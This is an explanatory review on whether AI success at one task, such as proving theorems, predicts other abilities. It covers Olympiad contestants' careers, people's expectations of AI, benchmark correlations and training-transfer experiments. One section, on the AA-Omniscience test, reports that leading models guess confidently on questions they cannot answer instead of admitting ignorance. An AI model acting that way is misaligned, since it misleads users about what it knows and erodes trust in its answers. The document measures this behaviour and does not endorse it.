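Sackett and colleagues expect ability to correlate more closely with what people can do at full effort than with what they do from day to day, which also depends on how hard they try. In US Army research in the 1980s, observers with checklists watched soldiers do tasks such as repairing a broken radio. Most soldiers would try hard while being watched, whatever they did in an ordinary week. Writing a proof is also a short task with a clear goal, whereas a research project requires months of good work with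 nobody checking each step.

### Olympiad contestants who became mathematicians

The closest human parallel to inferring research skill from a proof is predicting people's later careers from their success in the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school students attempt six problems worth seven points each. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) used databases of mathematics doctorates, publications and citations to follow all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000.

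Contestants with higher Olympiad scores did better on every measure, though there were reasons to expect a weak link. Olympiad problems have known solutions, which contestants must find quickly, without books or colleagues, while research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses. The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. After adjustment for country and year, each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Over one standard deviation, that compounds to about a third more publications and 60% more citations.

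All the contestants had already come through national selection, which should have weakened the relationship by narrowing the range of ability, yet it still held. Points on the harder problems also predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones, as one would expect if fewer people without research ability can solve the harder ones. Gold medallists with a mathematics doctorate were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments. Only about nine of the 4,710 contestants won one, so the multiple is imprecise, but it is too large to dismiss.

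The scores leave a lot unexplained. Only 22% of contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics. Contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than those from high-income countries with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule could not establish why. Poorer countries tend to have weaker universities, and talented people there may need better-paid work. Contestants from those countries may also have trained harder for the Olympiad. If so, the same score would reflect less mathematical ability, as can happen when an AI agent is trained on the source task.

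A high score might also help cause the later success. Agarwal and Gaule suggest that it could raise a student's confidence or help the student get into a better university, but they could not test this directly.

The study's timing limits what it implies about machines. It relates teenagers' scores to their work over the next 15 to 34 years, and most of those who did research first spent years learning how from other mathematicians. High scorers may have become good researchers because they learned quickly or because they loved the subject enough to persist. The correlation is therefore evidence that a strong contestant would make a good researcher after training, which is a weaker claim than saying the contestant could already do research. AI systems now solve Olympiad problems, but people often want to infer from this what a system can do immediately, without such training.

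### What people expect of AI

People also expect an AI system that is good at one task to be good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) compared people's expectations of themselves, other people and AI agents. Participants expected an agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

People generalise selectively, however. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them its answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs likely to produce a change.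 They collected 18,972 responses.

The responses were regular enough that a small language model trained on them could predict fairly well which pairs would change people's minds. It predicted, for example, that a wrong answer about chemistry would affect expectations about metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom would not affect expectations about arithmetic. Such inferences would be reasonable about a person but sometimes failed badly for AI. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly answered an economics question that required a calculation, then got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It also kept track of footballers swapping positions in one puzzle but failed on an almost identical one. In both cases, seeing the first answer had made participants more confident about the second.

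A more capable model can therefore serve its users worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. Users who conclude that the second, more capable model can do all mathematics will give it single-variable problems and get wrong answers. Users of the first model might correctly conclude that it can do only arithmetic, and so make fewer mistakes.

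To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers tested eight from 2023 or earlier, scoring how well people's predicted expectations matched the models' answers. For users who would rely on a model if they were at least 50% sure of its answer, GPT-4 came first, with a score of 0.569. For users who required 99% confidence, it came last, with 0.379. But the best model at that threshold scored only 0.392, and the scores came from just 500 sampled pairs of questions, so GPT-4's last place could be due to chance. There is firmer evidence that it lost its lead when mistakes mattered more.

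Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that one rule people use is to assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests to adults and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. The adults averaged 67%, and did much worse on some problems than on others. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, but its success was almost unrelated to how hard people found a problem, and it failed about one in five of the problems that people found easy.

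A separate group of 911 people then predicted ChatGPT's performance. They gave it about a 90% chance of solving the problems that were easiest for people, which was too high, and 65% for the hardest, which was too low. After a success on one of the hardest problems, their estimate of whether ChatGPT would solve another problem was about 13 percentage points higher than after a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered their estimate by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

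Inferring a person's other abilities from success on a hard task is correct Bayesian reasoning, because the standard models of exam performance imply that successes on hard questions and failures on easy ones are the most informative. The inference goes wrong for an AI when a problem's difficulty for humans does not affect the AI's chance of solving it, because success on a "hard" problem is then no better evidence than success on any other. A theorem that mathematicians failed to prove for a century is an extreme example of a problem that is hard for humans, but their failure is only indirect evidence of how often agents without research ability could prove it.

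Experience did not fully correct the error. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything and 55% found the best policy. When the researchers presented it as an impersonal black box, 15% used it for everything and 73% found the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux picked the problems to make overuse likely, so the rates would not carry over to ordinary use, but the comparison between the two presentations is fair.

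The same habit can also make people too pessimistic. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents mistakes by a real parenting chatbot, most of whose answers were very useful. The answers they saw were all equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others were bizarre. The bizarre ones reduced people's confidence by 80% more, and only 39% of those who saw them asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the humanlike mistakes.

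ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and current models would probably make few mistakes on those school problems. Even at the time, Dreyfuss and Raux did not present its results as describing the best models. Their evidence about how people reason does not depend on the model, although people's expectations may also have changed as they gained experience with AI.

### Whether human exams are valid for machines

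*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025), a later paper that Vafa and Mullainathan co-wrote, raises a more basic objection. It argues that a few exam questions can test understanding only because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every example wrong in the same way, so a question or two will reveal the mistake.

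Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, *f\**, is correct. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that no person can answer correctly without having the correct interpretation. In symbols, if *f* is an interpretation that a person might hold and *f* = *f\** on every question in the keystone, then *f* = *f\** everywhere. A language model might have an interpretation that no person would hold, one that matches *f\** on the keystone but differs from it elsewhere. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend. A human exam is therefore valid for models if models can misunderstand concepts in the same ways that people can.

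Their abstract goes further and claims that human exams are valid *only* if models misunderstand as people do. That is too strong, because an exam only has to catch the misunderstandings that models actually have. No person would classify every poem as a haiku, but a model that did would still fail a test that included a sonnet. The argument does establish that an exam's record with people doesn't guarantee it will catch a model's mistakes, so someone has to check whether it does.

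Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, the researchers asked it to use the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that did not rhyme. The models failed 40% of the time when producing an example and 40% of the time when editing one. The paper reports a failure rate of 0.55 for classifying examples, on a scale where 1 means random guessing, so the models were wrong about 27% of the time.

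The models also contradicted themselves. The researchers asked each one for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether its answer was an example. On the same scale, GPT-4o's rate of contradiction was 0.64, or about one answer in three. The rate for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was 0.03. In a third test, models wrote new questions on topics where they had already answered a benchmark question correctly, then answered them and graded the answers. About 31% of the time, their grades conflicted with their own answers. On this test o3-mini did slightly worse than average, so its consistency in the previous one did not carry over.

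One objection is that a definition is a poor test of understanding even for people, since students can recite definitions they cannot apply. Mancoridis and colleagues added classification questions to the keystone and found that models which passed the longer test did only modestly better. However, they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions without a mistake. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

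Another objection is that people might fail these tasks too. The paper responds with examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, but it reports no human scores on the same tasks. Without those scores, nobody can tell how much of the 40% is specific to machines. Some of the psychology questions were also open to interpretation, since they asked whether posts from an online forum showed a particular bias, and experts gave the answers based on their opinions.

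Another reply accepts the findings but holds that one ability can predict another as long as the two correlate across models, even if models do not resemble people. The paper's results give this some support. Across the seven models, the failure rates for classifying and producing examples have a correlation of about 0.8, those for producing and editing about 0.7, and those for classifying and editing about 0.3. Seven models are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the two extreme ones account for most of the pattern, but the failures do not look random. By contrast, the models nearly always defined concepts correctly, even ones they applied badly. A correct definition therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that a model can apply the concept. Anyone could discover this by testing models, without a theory of how they understand concepts.

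Mancoridis and colleagues concede part of this. They accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on other questions from the same source. They are concerned with different tasks. A correlation between scores on different tasks can mislead because it shows only which models do better than others. If every model applied concepts much worse than it defined them, the two scores could still correlate perfectly. To know whether a model is good enough for a job, an evaluator must also have measured how well some models do that job.

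Correlations across models have a further weakness that correlations across people mostly lack, because models, as Krakauer points out, are not a sample from a natural population. Developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, train models on overlapping data, and often aim at known benchmarks. The contingent explanation, that scores rise together because of developers' choices, is therefore more plausible for models than for people.

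## Correlations in the scores of many models

Public leaderboards list the scores of hundreds of models on dozens of benchmarks. They provide the most direct evidence of how strongly abilities correlate in AI systems, since using them requires no analogy with people. Researchers have used them to measure how strongly scores on different benchmarks correlate, and how much of that correlation remains among models of similar age, size or overall strength.

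### From scores to factors

The analysis starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Correlating every pair of columns gives a correlation matrix, which for 12 benchmarks contains 66 distinct correlations between benchmarks. Researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models on the two benchmarks. Scores bunch up near 0% and 100%, which makes the gaps between them hard to compare but does not change their order.

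Principal component analysis then looks for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If all the columns have the same spread, and each of p benchmarks correlates r with every other, this first component accounts for a share of the total variation equal to

(1 + (p − 1)r) / p

With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, one component explains 81% of the variation in scores. Such a result therefore largely restates that the average correlation is high. It isn't separate evidence of a single underlying ability.

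Factor analysis first splits each score into a part shared with other benchmarks and a part peculiar to that benchmark, such as the effect of odd wording or a strict answer format. It then looks for factors only in the shared part. A benchmark's *loading* on a factor is the weight that links them. Kearns expected factors to predict scores on new tasks better than components do, because components also include the part peculiar to each benchmark. Factors gave smaller errors on 12 of 19 held-out tasks, but the average difference was not statistically significant.

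The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. One common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in tables of random numbers of the same size. Zhu notes that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, using 29 models and 27 tasks. Maimon and colleagues found eight in 2026, using 60 models, 44 benchmarks and more permissive rules. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported in 2024 that scores on 12 tests had a mean correlation of 0.73 across 591 models, and that the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with model size. Also in 2024, Ruan and colleagues used a few principal components to predict how models would do on other tasks, including agentic ones.

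### Epoch AI's index

In Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks, the median correlation between two benchmarks' scores is 0.68 if they are in different subject categories and 0.79 if they are in the same one, although one sentence on Epoch's page swaps the two figures. The categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and everything else. Squaring these correlations shows that one benchmark explains about 46% of the variation in another across categories and about 62% within them. A mathematics score is therefore a fairly good guide to a coding score, but a better guide to other mathematics scores.

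Some of these pairs had as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks will have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Epoch AI also warns that the range of release dates matters a great deal. One of its benchmarks is the time horizon from METR, an independent evaluator. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Those scores cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another benchmark, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking of some of them may differ from the rankings on other tests. The median correlation across such benchmarks therefore depends on the periods they cover as well as on the link between abilities.

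Because the correlations were so high, Epoch AI created the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score is

σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores together. The index can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

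Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They acknowledge that no single number can capture a model's capabilities, and say they chose one for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains an average of 81% of the variation. The index is partly based on those scores, so it would probably predict a new benchmark less well. Comparing the index with METR's time horizons is a fairer check. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Evidence pooled from many kinds of task was a better guide to the time horizon than success on one kind, though here too the models spanned several years.

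The formula's errors suggest that developers specialise. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The second principal component in Epoch AI's data shows a similar pattern, contrasting agentic tasks with vision and advanced mathematics. Its weights run from 0.42 for the agentic benchmark The Agent Company to −0.35 for a test of vision, with −0.26 for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. A second component must have weights of both signs when the first has only positive ones, but this doesn't determine which benchmarks fall on each side.

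Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can have a low general index despite being very capable in its own field. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as the general one. In its example, a model has a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155. Judging that model's general capability by its mathematics index would overestimate it by 5 points, a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

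A single scale cannot rank people and models correctly on every test, because most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. An August 2026 extension of the index instead uses four skills: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older kinds of question answering. It places the best models above committees of human experts on scientific knowledge but below individual experts on abstract reasoning. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, so the four skills depend heavily on added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything. Without those assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of skills.

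### Whether work benchmarks measure something separate

Zhu used more recent scores to examine whether benchmarks of practical work measure a separate ability. The scores came from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, on 6 July 2026, and covered 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks represent work. GDPval, created by OpenAI, uses tasks from paid professional jobs, and judges compare the models' outputs in pairs. In Terminal-Bench, an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, and in two versions of τ-Bench, an agent deals with simulated customers. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions.

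Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.79. The work benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. The first component accounted for as much variation as 9.5 average benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept only that factor, because the second component accounted for the variation of just 0.91 benchmarks, while random tables of the same size reached 1.57. By that test, the work benchmarks do not measure a separate ability.

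Zhu extracted three factors anyway, to see how dominant the first was. It accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, but its share fell to 59.6% after Zhu removed the trend with release date from every benchmark. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop and with one twice as large. With only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. Parallel analysis still found a single factor after the release-date adjustment.

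These shares do not show how much the correlations fell, because a factor's share of the shared variation can stay the same while every correlation shrinks. The loadings after the date adjustment are more useful here, and the table gives them for five of the benchmarks, with descriptive names for the three factors.

| Benchmark | Subject | Work factor | Knowledge factor | Physics factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
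| GDPval | professional tasks | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | command-line tasks | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert academic knowledge | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| CritPt | research-level physics | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

GDPval (professional work) and CritPt (hard physics) load on separate work and physics factors, but these two factors correlate at 0.67. The knowledge and physics factors correlate at 0.72. Combined with the loadings, these correlations imply that GDPval and CritPt scores correlate at about 0.63 after adjusting for release date. Solving hard physics problems would then be substantial evidence of skill at professional tasks, even among models of the same age. The estimate is rough because no standard rule supports extracting three factors and the interval for GDPval's loading on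 the work factor runs from 0.44 to 0.99.

Zhu also hid each work benchmark in turn, predicted its scores from the other 11, and tested the predictions on configurations left out of the fitting. Release timing and model scale alone explained 46% of the variation in the hidden scores. A single index, the average of the other 11 scores, explained 77%, and three factors explained 81%. A model's other scores therefore predict the hidden score much better than its age and size do, and their average predicts it nearly as well as the three factors.

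The improvement from 77% to 81% was statistically clear with the linear methods that fitted best. With methods based on decision trees, which fitted worse overall, the change was in the opposite direction. Three factors also helped the linear methods predict the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to work.

The single index had a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations, which is small compared with the differences across the whole leaderboard. But if models released in the same month vary only half as much, that error is nearly a full standard deviation of their scores. For one model, Grok 4.3 without reasoning, Zhu's three-factor model underestimated the GDPval score by 1.14 standard deviations.

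The 77% also overstates how well academic tests alone predict performance on work tasks. Zhu predicted GDPval from 11 other benchmarks, which included three other work benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and both versions of τ-Bench. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four work benchmarks at once would have been a sharper test.

### Holding size or overall strength fixed

Zhu adjusted for release date because developers seldom publish the sizes of their latest models. Kearns adjusted for size itself, using 4,395 open models, whose sizes are known because anyone can download their parameters. Kearns correlated their scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of puzzles and language problems. The mean correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and adjusting for size lowered it to 0.48. Before the adjustment, correlations ranged from 0.93 between two tasks that involve recalling details from a list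 to 0.11 between a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars.

The dominant factor, which Kearns took to be mostly a proxy for model size, explained 72% of the shared variation. A statistical model that included size and assumed an S-shaped relation between ability and score instead produced three smaller factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Including size did not cause this change, since a version with the S-shaped relation but without size produced almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). Whether AI models appear to have one main ability or several can therefore depend on the assumed shape of the curve relating ability to score.

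Kearns also tested whether the relation between estimated abilities and scores holds for the highest scores, which bears on record-breaking systems. For each subtask, Kearns fitted the relation to the lowest 80% of scores, then used it to predict the top 20%. On 13 of the 19 subtasks, the errors were smaller for the top scores than for those used in the fitting, perhaps partly because scores vary less at the top. On a few subtasks, they were far larger. The mean squared error rose from 1.7 to 5.9 for a task about sequences of events, and from 0.5 to 4.8 for the puzzle about liars.

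Thousands of related models also provide less evidence than thousands of independent ones would. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied the same leaderboard and noted that many entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Entries that share a base model are not independent, so a correlation across all the entries may look precise when it depends on a few model families.

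Correlations fall much further when researchers hold models' overall strength fixed. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 open image-reading models on 13 tasks, including transcribing a page, extracting names and answering questions about charts. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.66, but it fell to 0.09 after the researchers controlled for each model's average on the remaining tasks. They concluded that the tasks measure separable skills and that performance on one reveals little about another once model quality is controlled for.

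But a single shared ability would produce almost the same drop. Suppose one ability explains all the correlations and every pair of tasks correlates 0.66. The average of the 11 remaining tasks then correlates 0.79 with each task in a pair. That average accounts for a correlation of 0.63 within the pair, which leaves a partial correlation of (0.66 − 0.63)/(1 − 0.63), or about 0.08. Controlling for an average of similar tasks removes what the tasks have in common, so it pushes the result towards zero by design. Standard measurement models assume that no correlation remains once the underlying ability is fixed, which Hardy and colleagues call *local independence*. The 0.09 is therefore not evidence that the skills are unrelated.

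Which of the two figures to use depends on what the observer already knows about the model. Someone who has seen it do one document task and knows nothing else about it should use 0.66. The other figure is for someone who already knows its scores on 11 other document tasks and would learn little from one more.

Other results in the study are better evidence of separate skills. After the control, pairs of tasks from the same family, such as two kinds of transcription, had a mean correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.07 for pairs from different families. There were only seven same-family pairs, but a difference this large would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.009). Specialised models had the most uneven scores. Nanonets-OCR-s, built for reading documents, was the second-best transcriber of the 45 models, but 33 models beat it overall. dots.ocr scored 75.6 out of 100 on transcription and 0.3 on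 extracting names, because it answered every request with a description of the page's layout. Good transcription was a sign of good overall performance among general-purpose models, but a poor indicator for models built mainly to transcribe.

Grading can also create correlations. A model from the Qwen family wrote the reference answers, and Qwen models scored 7.8 points higher than other models of the same size. Their advantage averaged 8.7 points on tasks graded by similarity to those answers and 2.7 points on the two tasks graded in other ways. A shared writing style probably raised their scores on many tasks at once, so part of the 0.66 may not come from ability.

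A model's size explained 41% of the variation in average scores, while its family explained 85%. Developers' methods evidently matter a lot, but this is compatible with both the deep and the contingent explanations of why scores rise together.

### Predicting professional tasks and everyday reasoning

Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, tested whether cheap benchmarks could predict GDPval scores. For 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations, they had one language model play a worker and write questions, and another judge the answers. They estimate that the questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's. The rank correlation across ten models between the cheap benchmark score and the GDPval score for the same occupation averaged 0.67. In most comparisons, the cheap benchmarks predicted GDPval scores at least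 as well as general capability benchmarks did.

A correlation of 0.67 among ten models has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations narrows the interval less than one might expect, because the same ten models appear every time. The true correlation may be higher. Wan and colleagues compared two sets of questions about the same work activities, one from real users and one generated, and the two sets also correlated at only 0.67 on average. If short tests of the same activity agree no better than that, much of the disagreement with GDPval may be noise.

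Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found weaker correlations. They gave 23 open models four well-known tests of common sense and eight tasks that should require it, such as recognising sarcasm or an indirect request. The tests were consistently good predictors of performance on only two of the tasks, one about characters' false beliefs and the other about whether a sequence of physical events is plausible. For some tasks, the correlation was negative.

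Choosing a model by its common-sense scores would not have worked well. On average, the top three models on a test and the top three on a task had little more than one model in common. Models moved by an average of six places between the two rankings, compared with the 7.7 places expected for two unrelated rankings of 23 models.

A test's subject was also a poor guide to what it predicted. Tests and tasks that supposedly drew on the same kind of common sense, such as social or physical reasoning, correlated less on average than mismatched pairs. The correlations also depended on wording. WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to, correlated 0.88 with the false-belief task, but a paraphrased version of WinoGrande correlated only 0.35 with it.

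When Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on other benchmarks, none of the correlations remained statistically significant. This may be because 23 models are too few to support many controls and some tasks had only a few dozen questions. In a separate analysis, adding the common-sense scores greatly improved predictions of scores on the false-belief and physical tasks for model families left out of the fitting. The tests are therefore somewhat informative, but much less than one would expect from their names.

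Gevers and Daelemans's results differ from Zhu's 77% partly because Zhu combined 11 benchmarks to predict another, while they mostly compared one test with one task. An observer who has seen an agent succeed at a single kind of problem likewise has only one kind of result to predict from.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Models of similar general strength can differ widely in how often they admit that they don't know something. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses on the questions that it cannot answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

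Four models are too few to calculate a meaningful correlation, and the firm ran them at different effort settings. But all four are leading models, so general strength is unlikely to explain why their rates of wrong answers to questions beyond their knowledge range from 4% to 59%.

An overall score can hide this difference. The main AA-Omniscience score rewards knowledge and deducts marks for wrong answers, and in Zhu's data it correlated positively with every other benchmark. Stronger models know more, which can raise their scores even if they guess just as often. A proof checked in Lean hides the difference completely, because an agent that guesses constantly can end up with the same proof as one that recognises its own mistakes. In research without such a checker, the agent that guesses would be much less useful.

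### Abilities and systems outside the tables

A leaderboard gives no direct evidence about an ability that none of its benchmarks measure, and benchmark selection favours tasks with clear scores. Epoch AI's index, for example, requires a score between 0 and 1, which excludes benchmarks that only rank models by comparing their outputs in pairs. GDPval uses such comparisons and is closer to fuzzy work than most benchmarks are, but it tests separate tasks, not the choice of a research direction over several years.

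Going through an intermediate benchmark does not solve the problem. Suppose that proving theorems correlates 0.8 with GDPval scores, and that GDPval scores correlate 0.6 with research skill. Multiplying the two gives 0.48, but that is correct only if theorem-proving and research skill have nothing in common beyond what GDPval measures. If a and b are the two known correlations, the unknown one can lie anywhere between

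ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Even if the two correlations are fairly strong, at 0.8 and 0.6, the correlation between proofs and research can be anywhere from zero to an almost perfect 0.96.

The systems whose successes prompt the inference are also often missing from the tables. Zhu limits the results to the 96 configurations in the sample, all from a public leaderboard. No row in any of these tables is for a system like the one behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and a team of agents may have different strengths from a single copy of the same model. Running more copies helps most where a checker can pick out the correct answer, so it could raise a system's score on proofs far more than on judging which question to study.

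## Training experiments on whether one skill brings others

Scores from existing models show which abilities occur together, but not how different training would have changed a model's abilities. To find that out, an experimenter can train a copy of a model on a single skill, then test both the copy and the original on other skills. Because the two have the same size and the same earlier training, any difference between their scores is due to the added training or to chance. Researchers call a gain on an untrained skill *transfer*.

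Most of these experiments start from a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had little or no training in answering requests. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In *reinforcement learning*, it makes its own attempts and learns to produce more of whatever earns a high reward, such as a correct final answer.

### Mathematics taught in two ways

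*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open models that were strong at mathematics after extra training in reasoning. It compared each model with the version before that training on mathematics, other reasoning tasks (code, science, planning and medical exams) and non-reasoning tasks (such as answering questions about a passage or following formatting instructions).

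They conclude in their abstract that most models that succeed in mathematics fail to transfer their gains. That is too sweeping, because 14 of the 15 models with listed results improved on other reasoning tasks. The losses were on non-reasoning tasks, where all nine models trained with supervised fine-tuning got worse and five of the six trained with reinforcement learning improved. This comparison is not entirely fair to supervised fine-tuning, because seven of its nine models started from versions that already followed instructions well and so had more to lose, while all six reinforcement learning models started from base models.

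Huan and colleagues removed that difference in a controlled experiment by training copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's correct solutions and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks of each kind.

| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
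|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper gives the average as 60.0, but its four scores average 51.0.) The two trained models look nearly equal from their mathematics scores alone, but one scores less than half as much as the other on non-reasoning tasks.

The averages exaggerate how much reasoning improved. The score on one of the four reasoning benchmarks, a multiple-choice test of planning, rose from 10.7 to more than 65 under both methods. Guessing would normally score higher than 10.7, so the base model was probably failing to answer in the required format, and the training fixed that. On the other three benchmarks, supervised fine-tuning raised the average by only 0.9 points and reinforcement learning by 9.5.

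Some of the losses may also be failures to answer properly. On a test of telling facts from fabrications, the score fell from 35.7 to 2.3 after supervised fine-tuning, again much worse than guessing. Huan and colleagues found that this model had picked up the habits of long mathematical reasoning and used them where they did not belong. When asked to write a resignation email, it filled its response with words like "wait" and "alternatively". A model like this may still have the ability the test was meant to measure, but a user would get little benefit from it.

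Huan and colleagues argue that imitating another model's text changes a model's behaviour everywhere, while reinforcement learning adjusts only what affects the reward. They measured how far each model's word probabilities had moved from the base model's. On a test of following instructions, the shift was 0.283 for a second supervised fine-tuned model, which imitated shorter solutions, and 0.019 for the model trained with reinforcement learning. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was also 50 times as high in the supervised runs, so some of the damage may come from that setting rather than from imitation.

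Later studies broadly agree that models do better on tasks they weren't trained on when training includes reinforcement learning than when it uses only supervised fine-tuning. *MedCalc-R1* (2026), which trained models on medical calculations, found that supervised fine-tuning alone made them worse at unseen tasks, while adding reinforcement learning made them better than the base models. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved other skills better, but the gains outside mathematics were limited. Preserving other skills supports the inference from success on proofs to research ability much less than improving them would.

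### Subjects that need their own training

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared transfer between subjects. They built Guru, a set of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (mostly predicting what a program will output) and questions about tables. They took 3,000 problems from each subject, trained a separate model on each set by reinforcement learning, and tested every model on all six subjects. The patterns of transfer were very similar for base models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

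The models improved substantially at mathematics, code and science whichever subject they had trained on, but improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless they had trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base models' original training data contained a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice at reasoning helped the models use that material. They suggest that the data contained much less of the other three subjects, so the models still had to learn them.

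The suggestion is plausible, because other researchers had already raised models' mathematics scores with rewards that were random or even wrong. Such rewards cannot teach mathematics, so they must work by *elicitation*, meaning the prompting, tools and training that get a system to show abilities it already has. A rise in a mathematics score after training on code may therefore reflect mathematical ability the model already had, so it is weak evidence that the two subjects draw on a common skill. However, the effect of random rewards was strongest in Qwen models, which Cheng and colleagues also used, so other models might show less transfer.

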